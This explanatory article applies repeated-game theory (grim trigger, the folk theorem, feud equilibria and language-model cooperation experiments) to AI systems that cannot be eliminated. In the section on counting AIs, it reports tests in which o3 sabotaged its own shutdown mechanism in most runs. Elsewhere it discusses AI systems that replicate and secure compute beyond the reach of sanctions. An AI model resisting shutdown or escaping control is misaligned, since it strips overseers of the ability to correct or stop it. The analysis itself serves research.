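# Infinitely repeated games between agents that cannot be eliminated

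## Players who can be hurt but not removed

An infinitely repeated game is a game theory model in which the same players face the same choice round after round, with no last round. Economists use it to study cartels, and political scientists use it to study rival states. It can also be used to study whether two advanced AI systems will cooperate or fight without end if they can damage each other for as long as they run but neither can destroy the other.

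An *invulnerable player* is one that no action can remove from the game, though its payoffs can fall. Few human rivals are like this, since people die, firms go bankrupt and armies surrender. Software is a better candidate. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and much of the difficulty is that models are easy to copy. The weights of the top open models (the learned numbers that make up a model) take up about one terabyte. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, but only a few are needed to run it. A government that has deleted every copy of a model may be unable to prove this to a rival. An AI system with backups in several countries would be hard to remove but fairly easy to hurt, since an opponent could cut off its computing power, corrupt its data or wreck its dealings with third parties.

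The assumption that players cannot be removed is an idealisation. Barnett notes that most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) bases part of its plan for deterrence between states on the premise that they can sabotage each other's AI projects.

A player that is hard to remove is not necessarily hard to hurt. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that once an uncontrolled AI system can replicate and secure its own computing power, sanctions, legal liability and even physical force may lose their effect, so that no threat of retaliation could coerce it. The ability to copy itself doesn't justify that conclusion alone. Backups protect a system's existence, but they do much less to protect whatever it is trying to achieve, which a rival can still attack.

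Whether an AI can be removed from a game depends on what counts as the player. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, leaves open whether all copies of a model's weights make up one agent. A copy's goals might concern only itself, in which case its success or failure would not matter to the original. The paper cites tests by Palisade Research in which o3, an older OpenAI model, sabotaged its own shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already avoided shutdown did so more often when their instructions described the running copy as the only one, which suggests that at least some models care about their copies. If each copy is a separate player, deleting one removes a player. Only the whole family of copies could plausibly be a player that cannot be removed, because deleting one copy would injure the family without eliminating it.

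### The vocabulary of repeated games

The *stage game* is the single-round game that the players repeat. The textbook chapter *Repeated Games* describes two construction firms that bid for city contracts every quarter. If both bid high, each earns 3. If one undercuts the other, the undercutter earns 5 and the other earns 0. If both bid low, each earns 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma because each firm earns more by bidding low whatever the other does, yet both earn more if they both bid high than if they both bid low. Bidding high is called cooperating, and bidding low is called defecting.

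A *strategy* is a complete plan for the repeated game that assigns an action, or a set of probabilities over actions, to every possible history of play. Tit-for-tat, for example, is the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. Each firm has 32 strategies in a two-round game and 2,097,152 in a three-round game, not counting those that randomise.

Endless streams of payoffs need a common measure. The *discount factor*, written δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a player gives to the next round relative to this one. It combines time preference with the chance that the game continues. A firm that values next quarter's money at 98% of this quarter's, and sees a 90% chance of another contract, has δ = 0.98 × 0.90 = 0.882. Where δ stands for the chance of continuing and nothing else, the game lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, so δ = 0.9 means ten rounds. If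 g₀, g₁, g₂ and so on are a player's payoffs in successive rounds, its *discounted average payoff* is

(1 − δ)(g₀ + δg₁ + δ²g₂ + …)

The factor 1 − δ is included for convenience. Slantchev (2004) explains in *Game Theory* that it puts the repeated game and the stage game in the same units, so a payoff of 3 in every round averages exactly 3. A firm that earns 0 in the first round and 3 in every later round averages 3δ, which is 2.7 when δ is 0.9 and 1.5 when δ is 0.5.

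The *minmax payoff* is the worst average payoff that others can force on a player who responds as well as possible. In the example of the two construction firms, the worst a rival can do is bid low every time, and the best reply is to bid low as well, which gives a payoff of 1. The rival may also randomise, and in some games it must do so to hold the player to the minmax payoff. Manea (2016), in *Repeated Games*, a set of MIT lecture slides, gives the example of matching pennies, a game in which one player wins 1 if two coins match and loses 1 if they differ. That player can always win 1 against a predictable rival, but a rival who tosses the coin holds the player's average payoff to 0.

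No equilibrium gives a player less than its minmax payoff, because the player could always ignore the future and make its best reply in each round. (Manea mentions one exception, which requires at least two opponents acting on correlated private information.) A payoff at least as high as the minmax payoff is *individually rational*.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. For example, two firms are in a Nash equilibrium if both bid low in every round, whatever has happened before. A *subgame-perfect equilibrium* also requires that no player gain by deviating after any history, including histories that the strategies would never produce, so no player gains by failing to carry out a threat.

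Slantchev illustrates the difference between Nash and subgame-perfect equilibrium with a strategy that cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever. Suppose both players use it and one defects once by mistake. The second player will defect in every later round, but the first player's strategy still prescribes cooperation in the next round, because the second has not defected yet. Following the strategy gives the first player 0 once and then 1 forever, a discounted average of δ, while defecting immediately gives 1 in every round. Since δ is less than 1, the first player does better by deviating, so the pair of strategies is not subgame-perfect, although it is a Nash equilibrium between patient players. The problem is solved if each player defects forever after any defection, including their own. This strategy is called *grim trigger*, and it remains an equilibrium after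 every history if the players are sufficiently patient.

The lack of a known last round matters for all of this because it keeps the firms from reasoning backward from the end. If the two firms knew that the tenth contract was the final one, both would bid low on it, since no retaliation could follow. Neither would then have a reason to hold back on the ninth, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier contract.

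*Monitoring* is what the players learn of past actions, and it comes in three kinds.

- Monitoring is *perfect* when everyone sees every action. A city that publishes all bids gives its contractors perfect monitoring.
- It is *public* when all players see the same noisy signal. The members of a cartel may see the market price but not each other's output, so a low price could mean that somebody cheated or that demand was weak.
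- It is *private* when each player sees a signal of its own. Two AI systems that each read only their own intrusion logs would be in this position, neither knowing what the other had noticed.

*Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) studies equilibria that hold at every sufficiently high discount factor, so that players don't need to know its exact value. It finds that this requirement rules out more behaviour as monitoring gets worse.

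### What invulnerability means formally

Two players are formally invulnerable when their game meets three conditions. First, both are present in the next round after every history, so no action can remove either one. Second, neither can leave, because each must choose in every round from the same list of actions, which does not include quitting. Third, payoffs are bounded below, meaning that no player's payoff in any round can fall below some fixed number, however low.

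The ordinary repeated game meets the first two conditions by construction, which may be why those conditions attract so little comment. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) models AI agents in online markets as a fixed, finite set of players who meet forever, each with a private discount factor and a payoff between 0 and 1 in every round. The agents are invulnerable, since none can go bankrupt or be switched off, but Kang asks instead whether their play settles near a Nash equilibrium.

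A floor under payoffs limits how much a player can lose in one round of punishment. Suppose a player can gain G by defecting now, and the others can respond with a single round of punishment that costs it L. The punishment deters if δL is at least G. For a very impatient player with δ = 0.1 and a gain of 2, a loss of 20 is enough. If L had no upper limit, some punishment would be large enough to deter any player who cared about the future at all, and a single round could deter as well as the threat of elimination. Manea describes a case of this kind, a market that firms can flood without limit, so that their payoffs also fall without limit. One round of punishment is then enough to sustain the best outcome the firms can reach. With a floor, severe punishment has to last longer, and whether it deters depends on how long it lasts and how much the players care about later rounds.

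### The running game

A small example, the *running game*, shows what the ability to hurt adds. It uses the construction firms' payoffs and gives each player a third action, Harm. Harm counts as defection, gives its user 1 less than defecting would, and lowers the target's payoff by 4. Each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

| | Cooperate | Defect | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | −4, 4 |
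| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | −3, 0 |
| **Harm** | 4, −4 | 0, −3 | −4, −4 |

When the row player harms and the column player defects, both count as defecting, so each starts with a payoff of 1. The row player loses 1 for attacking and ends with 0, and the column player loses 4 from being attacked and ends with −3. When both harm, each ends with 1 − 1 − 4 = −4, the lowest payoff in the game.

Defect is still the best reply to every action. It earns 5 against a cooperator, 1 against a defector and −3 against a player who harms, and the other two actions earn less in each case. Mutual defection therefore remains the only Nash equilibrium of a single round, and nobody would use Harm if the game were played only once.

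Adding Harm, an action no one would choose in a single round, lowers the minmax payoff from 1 to −3. Without Harm, the most hostile thing a rival can do is defect, and a player who defects in return gets 1. Once Harm is available, the rival can use it in every round, and the player's best reply is still to defect, which yields −3. The rival cannot push the payoff any lower by randomising, because a player who always defects earns some mixture of 5, 1 and −3. The textbook chapter *Repeated Games* defines individual rationality more narrowly, counting only payoffs above the stage game's equilibrium payoff, which is 1 with or without Harm. That definition would exclude the range from −3 to 1, which is where the payoffs in a lasting feud would fall.

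A punisher who holds a rival down to −3 earns 0 in each such round, but could earn 1 by defecting instead. A threat to harm forever is therefore not credible on its own. It can be part of a subgame-perfect equilibrium only if stopping would leave the punisher worse off than continuing.

When players cannot be eliminated, no attack can win the game outright. In the bargaining model of war that Goldstein applies to conflict between AI and humanity in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, fighting gives each side a chance at all the resources, minus what it loses in the war. If the resources total 100, the odds are even and each side loses 10 by fighting, war has an expected value of 40 for each. In the running game, an attack yields at most 4, for one round, and plain defection would have yielded 5. The target returns in the next round with all its options, so the only reason to use Harm is its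 effect on what the other player does later. The running game favors the target because every round starts from the same payoff table, so damage never accumulates, whereas Goldstein counts shifts in relative power among the main causes of war.

Players who cannot be eliminated also don't discount the future for the risk of their own destruction. If a player weights the next round at 0.98 but has a 10% chance of being destroyed before it arrives, its effective discount factor is 0.98 × 0.9 = 0.882. A player who cannot be destroyed keeps the full 0.98, unless outside events might end the game.

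The last consequence is that a player cannot escape punishment. If a player could quit the running game and receive 0 in every later round, nobody could hold it below 0, and its minmax payoff would rise from −3 to 0. An invulnerable player cannot quit, so its punishment can last as long as the other player continues it.

Three different views start from this common ground. One is that invulnerable players will cooperate, since neither can win by force and a defector can never escape. Another is that they can get stuck punishing each other forever, because the *folk theorem* (the result that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any feasible, individually rational average payoff in equilibrium) also covers payoffs well below that of mutual defection. The third is that theory alone cannot settle which of these will happen. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), a study of people and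 AI systems in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, points out that cooperation and mutual defection can both be equilibria of the same game, and the outcome depends on what each player expects the other to do. The views differ on four questions: whether elimination is truly impossible, how patient the players are, how well they observe each other, and whether a feud can end.

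## The case for lasting cooperation

The optimistic view starts from the fact that invulnerable players can never get rid of each other. In a one-off encounter, a player that cheats keeps whatever it gains. If the two must meet forever, the cheater also loses everything its rival would have gone on offering, and no single gain will make up for that loss if the player cares enough about later rounds.

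The players also don't have to carry out the threat as long as it works. If both expect a breach to end their cooperation for good, neither commits one. In the lecture slides *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don't Resemble Us*, Conitzer claims that sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation through grim trigger in any game. A little algebra shows how patient they have to be.

### The threshold for grim trigger

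Suppose both players in the running game use grim trigger. While nobody deviates, each earns 3 in every round, so each has a discounted average of 3. A player who switches to Defect earns 5 in that round. From the next round on both players defect and each earns 1. Counting from the round of the deviation, the deviator's discounted average is

(1 − δ) × 5 + δ × 1 = 5 − 4δ

Deviating doesn't pay if 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, which rearranges to

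δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

This condition is fairly easy to meet. If δ stands only for the chance of another round, δ = 0.5 means the game lasts two rounds on average. At δ = 0.882, the figure for the construction firm with a 90% chance of another contract, deviating brings an average payoff of about 1.47, compared with 3 for cooperating. At δ = 0.3, deviating brings 3.8, which is more than 3, so cooperation breaks down. Waiting to deviate does not help, because the player faces the same choice in every round of unbroken cooperation.

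Harm is the other way to deviate. It earns 4 against a cooperator and counts as defection, so it sets off the same response and gives the attacker an average of 4 − 3δ. This is less than the 5 − 4δ from Defect at every discount factor below 1, so any threat that deters Defect also deters Harm.

The threat is also credible, since against a player who will defect forever, defecting earns 1 per round while cooperating or harming earns 0.

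Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, gave the general result ("supergame" is an older word for an infinitely repeated game). Take any stage game with a Nash equilibrium, and any outcome that gives every player more than that equilibrium does. Sufficiently patient players can sustain the better outcome in a subgame-perfect equilibrium by threatening to revert to the one-round equilibrium forever. The textbook chapter *Repeated Games* derives the threshold for each player:

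δ ≥ (best deviation − cooperative payoff)/(best deviation − equilibrium payoff)

The fraction is always below 1 because the cooperative payoff exceeds the equilibrium payoff, so some degree of patience is always enough. Most work on perfect equilibrium in repeated games at the time assumed that players did not discount future payoffs, and Fudenberg and Maskin name Friedman as an early exception. Friedman (1973) corrected another proposition in the paper, but the argument about reversion doesn't depend on that proposition.

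A punisher needs no resolve to revert to the one-round equilibrium, since it would defect anyway if the future did not matter. But the threshold rises with the number of players. Debraj Ray's lecture notes, *Repeated Games* (2006), analyze a market in which the firm with the lowest price wins every customer. If n firms share the market at a high price, each can take all of it by undercutting slightly, and the threshold is 1 − 1/n. Two firms therefore need a δ of 0.5, and ten need 0.9.

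### What Axelrod's tournaments added

Friedman's theorem covers players who already expect each other to follow the equilibrium. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran computer tournaments without that shared expectation, in which programs written by different people played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another. Tit-for-tat won by cooperating for long stretches with many different partners, even though it can never earn more than its opponent within a match, because it defects only after the opponent has. Its success suggests that a simple, forgiving rule can do well among strangers.

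Another textbook chapter called *Repeated Games* presents the tournaments as an empirical demonstration that the threat of future punishment can sustain cooperation. The tournaments showed this for the programs that people happened to enter, but a lone tit-for-tat player among unconditional defectors would come last, because it loses the first round of every match and ties every later round.

The tournaments also did not show that tit-for-tat is an equilibrium between players who think ahead. Suppose both players use it, leaving Harm aside. A player who defects once and then returns to tit-for-tat earns 5 and 0 in alternation, an average of 5/(1 + δ), so cooperation holds only if δ is at least 2/3. After a mutual defection, tit-for-tat has both players defect forever, for 1 each. A player who instead cooperated once and then returned to tit-for-tat would earn 0 and 5 in alternation, which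 averages 2 when δ is 2/3 and more when δ is higher. Players patient enough to sustain cooperation with tit-for-tat would therefore gain by departing from it after a mutual defection, so it is never subgame-perfect in this game.

### When a harsher threat helps

Harm played no part in these results. Without it, mutual defection holds both players to their minmax payoff, so the threat of reverting to mutual defection can sustain every outcome that any credible threat could, as Ray's notes point out. Harm makes worse threats possible, but players with a δ of 0.5 or more don't need them. Two AI systems capable of seriously damaging each other could keep the peace by threatening only to stop cooperating.

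Less patient players could sustain cooperation by also threatening to use Harm. Suppose that after any deviation both players use Harm for one round and then return to cooperating, but repeat the round of Harm if anyone refuses to take part. A player who defects gains 2 now and loses 7 in the next round, getting −4 instead of 3. This deters defection if 7δ ≥ 2, or δ ≥ 2/7, about 0.29. The players would also carry out the punishment, because defecting during the round of Harm gains only 1 (−3 instead of −4) and restarts the punishment, which loses the defector 7 in the following round. No other threat could lower the threshold below 0.25. Since nobody can push a player below −3, a deviator is sure of at least 5 − 8δ, which is more than 3 whenever δ is below 0.25.

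A larger temptation has a similar effect. If defecting against a cooperator yielded 9 instead of 5, grim trigger would need a δ of at least (9 − 3)/(9 − 1) = 0.75. Punishing defection with one round of mutual Harm, followed by permanent defection, would lower this to 0.6.

*On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting* (Abreu, 1988) sets out the general theory of such threats. For each player there is a subgame-perfect equilibrium that is worst for that player, and together these equilibria form an *optimal penal code*. Abreu proved that if players don't randomise, any outcome they can sustain in a subgame-perfect equilibrium can be sustained with one path of intended play and one fixed punishment for each player. Players accept their own punishment because deviating from it would start it again, as in the round of Harm above.

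The same punishment can deter offences of different severity. In the running game, defecting against a cooperator lowers the cooperator's payoff by 3 and using Harm lowers it by 7, yet the same response deters both. Mailath, in *When and How the Punishment Must Fit the Crime*, found that a uniform response can fail if players move one after another within a round. Some outcomes then require a punishment that depends on what the offender did as well as on who it was. That may matter for AI systems that can react to each other in the middle of an operation.

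The benefit of a better punishment depends on the game. *A note on Abreu (1986)* (2005) summarises an earlier paper's argument that the severity of credible punishments sets the limits of collusion. In Abreu's example, which Ray's notes reproduce, two firms choose low, medium or high output.

- If both choose low, each earns 10. A firm that switches to medium while the other stays low earns 15. Both choosing medium is the one-round equilibrium and pays 7 each, so the threat of reverting to it works from δ = 5/8.
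- If both instead flood the market for one round, at −15 each, and then return to low output, cooperation works from δ = 3/5.
- A punishment aimed at the offender works from δ = 4/7. The offender earns −4 in the first round and 3 in every round after that, while its rival earns 5 and then 15. The rival has every reason to carry it out.

The whole improvement is from 0.625 to about 0.571, much less than the drop from 0.5 to 0.29 in the running game.

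Players can also give each other more to lose without increasing the level of violence. Conitzer describes two people who serve together on two committees, where the chair of each is more tempted to cheat. They can't sustain cooperation on either committee alone, and linking the committees doesn't help if the same person chairs both. They can cooperate if each chairs one, because a chair who cheats on one committee risks losing cooperation on the other.

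### Language models in repeated dilemmas

The theory describes players who calculate correctly. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how far language models behave like that. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, all since superseded. The models played in every possible combination, three times each, and made more than 50,000 decisions. The prompts told each model to maximise its own points and gave the actions neutral labels to make the models less likely to recognise a famous game.

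The four games were a prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, the traveler's dilemma and a trust game. In the public goods game, three players decide whether to pay into a pot that grows by half and is then split equally. In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. Both receive the lower price, and the seller who asked for less takes an extra 2 from the other. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest with another, who then decides whether to share the returns.

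The models played each game once on its own and then with four kinds of mechanism added:

- Under *repetition*, the same players met again with probability 0.8 after each round and saw the last three rounds.
- Under *reputation*, partners changed every round, but each player saw its new partner's record. A fuller version added the records of that partner's earlier partners.
- Under *mediation*, players could hand their decision to a mediator with a published plan. A good plan cooperates if everyone delegates and defects for those who delegate otherwise.
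- Under *contract*, players could agree on payments that depended on what each of them did.

The table gives average payoffs across all match-ups. The last two columns rescale the results so that 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. "After selection" refers to a simulation in which better-scoring models spread through the population.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | All four | After selection |
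|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone defects | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone cooperates | 2 | 1.5 | 5 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Single round | 1.10 | 1.02 | 2.19 | 4.56 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 1.77 | 1.17 | 3.08 | 9.31 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation | 1.41 | 1.09 | 2.12 | 8.00 | 0.32 | n/a |
| Reputation, fuller records | 1.36 | 1.05 | 2.07 | 6.55 | 0.23 | n/a |
| Mediation | 1.83 | 1.24 | 4.00 | 8.83 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
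| Contract | 1.84 | 1.44 | 4.13 | 8.67 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In single rounds, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time. Repetition moved the group more than half of the way to full cooperation without any outside enforcer. This supports the case for lasting cooperation, but the gains were uneven in a way that the theory does not explain. Cooperation should be easier to sustain in the traveler's dilemma, where grim trigger's threshold is 0.25, than in the trust game, where it is 0.625. Yet the models got only about a third of the possible gain in the traveler's dilemma and almost nine-tenths of it in the trust game. Several models also defected at high rates in the first round of the traveler's dilemma and the public goods game, when there was nothing yet to retaliate against.

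Repetition was much less effective when partners changed. The average fell from 0.59 to 0.32 when reputation replaced a fixed partner, and fuller records made it worse. In the traveler's dilemma, the models did slightly worse with reputation than with no mechanism. They even cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. The optimistic argument is strongest for two players who cannot avoid each other, and these results give little reason to extend it to a large population of AI systems that meet only occasionally.

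Tewolde and colleagues also varied the continuation probability in the prisoner's dilemma. Under repetition, the average payoff was 1.86 at a probability of 0.7, 1.77 at 0.8 and 1.84 at 0.9. The theory predicts little change across this range, because all three values are well above the threshold for sustaining cooperation, which is (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 0.5 with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. But the models may also have ignored the future, and a test at 0.3 or 0.4 would help distinguish the two explanations. The reputation results are harder to reconcile with the theory, since payoffs in the version with simpler records fell from 1.54 to 1.32 as the continuation probability rose from 0.7 to 0.9.

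Contracts and mediators probably did better because they depend less on what players expect of each other. Under repetition, cooperating is wise only if the other player will reward it. A well-designed contract makes cooperating the best choice whatever the others do. Of the contracts that the models proposed, 94% achieved this in the public goods game and 81% in the prisoner's dilemma. But someone has to enforce the payments or run the mediator honestly. AI systems that no authority can shut down may not have anyone to do this for them, in which case they would have to rely on repetition.

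None of the four games contains anything like Harm. The worst that one player can do to another is what it already does in the one-round equilibrium, so *CoopEval* measures whether models cooperate when the only threat is losing cooperation, not what they do when they can also attack.

### From possible to likely

All the theoretical results so far establish that a cooperative equilibrium exists. But everyone defecting forever is also an equilibrium at every discount factor, and the theorem in *CoopEval* explicitly does not rule it out. Ray warns in the notes that the theory gives no grounds for assuming that the best equilibrium will come about. The example is a group of firms that share a market at a price above the one that maximises their joint profit. Every firm would be better off if they all charged less, but sufficiently patient firms can be stuck at the higher price because each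 expects a price war if it cuts its price alone.

An optimist can reply that the players have a common interest in choosing the better equilibrium, since in the running game mutual cooperation gives each of them 3 and mutual defection gives each of them 1. *CoopEval* partly tests this with the stag hunt, where mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium of a single round and gives both players their highest payoff. The models averaged 3.67 out of 5 in single rounds and 4.79 with repetition. Mutual gain clearly influenced the models' choices, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o regularly failed to reach the better equilibrium even in this game.

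Cooperation may also be *focal*, meaning that players expect each other to choose it because it stands out. It is simple and treats both sides alike, which few other arrangements do. The models' written reasoning gives little support for this explanation. Tewolde and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to sort the reasoning into 15 kinds of justification, and it almost never appealed to social norms or to making a model's own strategy easy to read. It was mostly about the model's own payoffs and equilibrium play. When the games were repeated, it also covered trust and how to influence the other player.

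The best evidence for lasting cooperation comes from the simulated selection. It began with equal shares of the six models and ran for 1,000 steps, in which models that scored well against the current population increased their share. In single rounds, selection drove out the more cooperative models and lowered the average from 0.07 to 0.02. Under repetition, it raised the average from 0.59 to 0.99. Models that exploit others do well only while there are others to exploit, and their scores fall as the population adapts.

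In the running game, selection can favour cooperation if enough of the population already cooperates. Suppose a share x of the population uses grim trigger and the rest always defect. Grim trigger earns 3 against itself and δ against a defector. A defector earns 5 − 4δ against grim trigger and 1 against another defector. At δ = 0.8, grim trigger earns more on average when x exceeds 1/7, and it then takes over. Below that share, it dies out. At δ = 0.6, the threshold rises to 1/2. Selection therefore favours cooperation from a wide range of starting shares when players are patient, but not when almost everyone defects at the start.

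It is less clear that this kind of selection would act on invulnerable players. In *CoopEval*, a model becomes less common because users switch to a better one. Nobody can replace a player that cannot be removed, however badly it does, so selection could act on it only if it changes its own strategy after seeing that others earn more.

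## The case for permanent feuds

The threats that sustain cooperation can also sustain much worse outcomes. Friedman's theorem covers only outcomes that beat a one-round equilibrium for everyone, which in the running game means a payoff above 1 for each player. The pessimistic view relies on a stronger theorem that also covers payoffs below 1, down to the minmax payoff of −3. The added outcomes include *feud equilibria*, in which players keep harming each other because stopping would bring worse harm.

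### The folk theorem

Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved the stronger result. A pair of average payoffs is *feasible* if the players can produce it by mixing outcomes of the stage game, for example by cooperating in half the rounds and defecting in the rest. For two players, the theorem is this. Take any feasible pair of payoffs that gives each player strictly more than its minmax payoff. There is a discount factor below 1 such that, at every higher discount factor, some subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the players exactly those averages. (To hit the averages exactly, the players may need a random event that both can see, such as a public coin toss. Without one they can come close by alternating between outcomes.)

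Aumann and Shapley, and separately Rubinstein, had already proved a version for players who do not discount at all. In their strategies, players punish an offender for just long enough to cancel its gain, and then punish anyone who refuses to take part. These strategies can fail once players discount. In an example of Fudenberg and Maskin's, the punisher gets −2 in each round of punishment while the offender gets 0. The punisher must be threatened with a longer punishment than the one it is carrying out, whoever would carry out that longer punishment must be threatened with a still longer one, and so on. Players who discount care little about the distant rounds of a very long punishment, so no discount factor below 1 supports the whole chain of threats.

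Fudenberg and Maskin avoid the chain by making both players punish at once:

1. The players follow an agreed path that gives each of them an average of v.
2. After any deviation, each plays its minmax strategy against the other for T rounds, and then both return to the path.
3. If anyone deviates during those T rounds, the count starts again from the beginning.

In the running game, step 2 is T rounds of mutual Harm. The single round of Harm that supported cooperation from δ = 2/7 is this design with v = 3 and T = 1.

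Two conditions make it an equilibrium. Let b be the most a player can earn in any one round, and m what it earns when both players minmax each other. A player at the start of a punishment then has a discounted average of

P = (1 − δᵀ)m + δᵀv

The players stay on the path if v is greater than (1 − δ)b + δP, the most a deviator could get. They accept the punishment if P is greater than the minmax payoff. A player who shirks during the punishment gets at most its minmax payoff in that round, because its opponent is already punishing it as harshly as possible, and then faces the full T rounds again. If it shirked every time, it would get its minmax payoff forever.

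A longer punishment makes it easier to deter deviation but harder to keep P above the minmax payoff. When δ is close to 1, each extra round lowers P only slightly, so some length always does both.

Neither condition requires v to be good for anyone. In the running game, the same three steps work whether the average is 3 each or −2.75 each.

They also work for lopsided outcomes. Suppose one player defects in every round while the other cooperates, so that they earn 5 and 0, and any deviation brings one round of mutual Harm. The victim could gain 1 by defecting but would lose 4 in the next round, so it keeps cooperating if δ is at least 0.25. At the same δ it will also go through with the round of Harm. Without Harm this arrangement could not last, because the victim could secure 1 per round by always defecting. Sustaining this exploitation takes less patience than sustaining cooperation under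 grim trigger, which requires a δ of at least 0.5.

### Three or more players

With three players, there may be no combination of actions that holds everyone to their minmax payoff at the same time. Fudenberg and Maskin give an example in which each player picks one of two options, and all three earn 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. Any two players can hold the third to 0 by choosing differently from each other, so everyone's minmax payoff is 0. But however the three randomise, at least two of them must each choose the same option at least half the time. The remaining player can choose that option too and earn 1 with a probability of at least 1/4. Since all three always earn the same, no equilibrium can average less than 1/4 for anyone.

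The theorem holds for three or more players under a condition called *full dimensionality*, which requires the set of feasible, individually rational payoffs to have as many dimensions as there are players. Roughly, this means that each player's payoff can vary independently of the others'. The group can then minmax an offender for a while and afterwards give the punishers slightly higher payoffs, which they forfeit if they shirk.

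Several AI systems with different goals would normally meet this condition, but copies of one system that want exactly the same thing would not, because rewarding one would reward them all.

### A feud in the running game

Suppose both players repeat a four-round cycle, using Harm for three rounds and then Defect for one. Each earns −4 in each of the first three rounds and 1 in the fourth, an average of −2.75 per round. If either player deviates, both use Harm for the next four rounds and then restart the cycle from its first round. If either deviates during those four rounds of Harm, the four rounds start over.

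Checking one-round deviations is enough to confirm that this is a subgame-perfect equilibrium. If payoffs are bounded and players discount the future, a longer series of deviations can benefit a player only if some one-round deviation also does. The table compares discounted average payoffs at δ = 0.99, counting from the round being checked.

| Round | Continuing | Best deviation |
|---|---|---|
| First Harm of the cycle | −2.769 | −2.819 |
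| Second Harm | −2.756 | −2.819 |
| Third Harm | −2.744 | −2.819 |
| Defect | −2.731 | −2.789 |
| First round of punishment | −2.817 | −2.819 |
| Second round of punishment | −2.805 | −2.819 |
| Third round of punishment | −2.793 | −2.819 |
| Fourth round of punishment | −2.781 | −2.819 |

Neither player ever gains by deviating. In a round of Harm, the best deviation is to defect, which earns −3 instead of −4. In the Defect round, any other action earns 0 instead of 1. Deviating comes closest to being profitable at the start of the punishment, when it would earn 1 more immediately but postpone the rest of the cycle.

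The single round of Defect sustains the feud because it is the only relief either player gets, and a player who stops using Harm early never reaches it. Constant mutual Harm gives each player −4, which is below the minmax payoff, so a feud between invulnerable players can be an equilibrium only if it includes pauses in the Harm.

How often the players must pause depends on how patient they are. The next table is based on the simplest response to a deviation, which is to restart the cycle from its first round of Harm. No other response would allow a lower discount factor, because a player can always secure −3 and will not begin a cycle worth less than that.

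| Rounds of Harm before each Defect | Average payoff | Lowest δ that sustains it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | −2.33 | 0.64 |
| 3 | −2.75 | 0.87 |
| 4 | −3.00 | none below 1 |

Players must be more patient to sustain a feud with harsher punishments. If they respond to a defection by restarting the three-round cycle, a punished player averages −2.94 at δ = 0.90, which is just enough to sustain the feud. If they add one round of mutual Harm before restarting, the average at δ = 0.90 falls to −3.05. The player would rather defect forever and get −3, so the feud collapses. At δ = 0.93 the average with the added round is −2.96, and the feud holds. Four added rounds require a δ of about 0.96. Harsher punishment had the opposite effect on cooperation, where Harm lowered the threshold from 0.5 to 2/7. Cooperating players need a strong threat because the temptation to defect is large,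 whereas feuding players are already so close to −3 that there is little left to threaten them with.

A mild feud, with one round of Harm for each round of defection, therefore requires no more patience than the least demanding possible form of cooperation, so pessimists do not have to assume unusual players.

### A hundred prisoners

Jessica Taylor's *Hell is game theory folk theorems* (2023) is the best-known illustration of a feud equilibrium in writing about AI risk. It describes 100 prisoners who cannot die because their bodies repair themselves. Each has a dial that runs from 30 to 100, and the temperature in Celsius is the average of all the dials. Every prisoner wants the temperature as low as possible. All 100 dials stay at 99, even though turning one down would help its owner and everyone else, whatever the other dials are set to.

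The prisoners' rule is that everyone sets the dial to a required temperature, which starts at 99. If anyone goes below it, the required temperature for the next round is 100. Otherwise it is 99.

A prisoner who turns the dial down to 30 lowers the average by (99 − 30)/100 = 0.69 degrees for one round. The next round is then 1 degree hotter, at 100 instead of 99. The prisoner therefore gains nothing by deviating if δ is at least 0.69.

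The threat also has to be credible, because a prisoner who sets the dial to 100 makes its own cell hotter. Turning the dial down to 30 during the round of punishment would lower the temperature by (100 − 30)/100 = 0.70 degrees, but it would bring a second round at 100, again raising that round's temperature by 1 degree. Prisoners with a δ of at least 0.70 will carry out the punishment, so the arrangement is subgame-perfect. A prisoner's minmax payoff corresponds to 99.3 degrees, the average when one dial is at 30 and 99 are at 100. Patient enough prisoners could sustain any temperature between 30 and 99.3.

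*Explaining “Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems”*, a later post by another writer, makes the punishment permanent instead of a single round at 100. Readers correctly objected that nobody would carry this out. If the others will keep their dials at 100 forever whatever a prisoner does, that prisoner gains by turning down their own dial, because nothing worse can follow. The objection doesn't apply to Taylor's original, where the prisoners can expect to return to 99 after the punishment.

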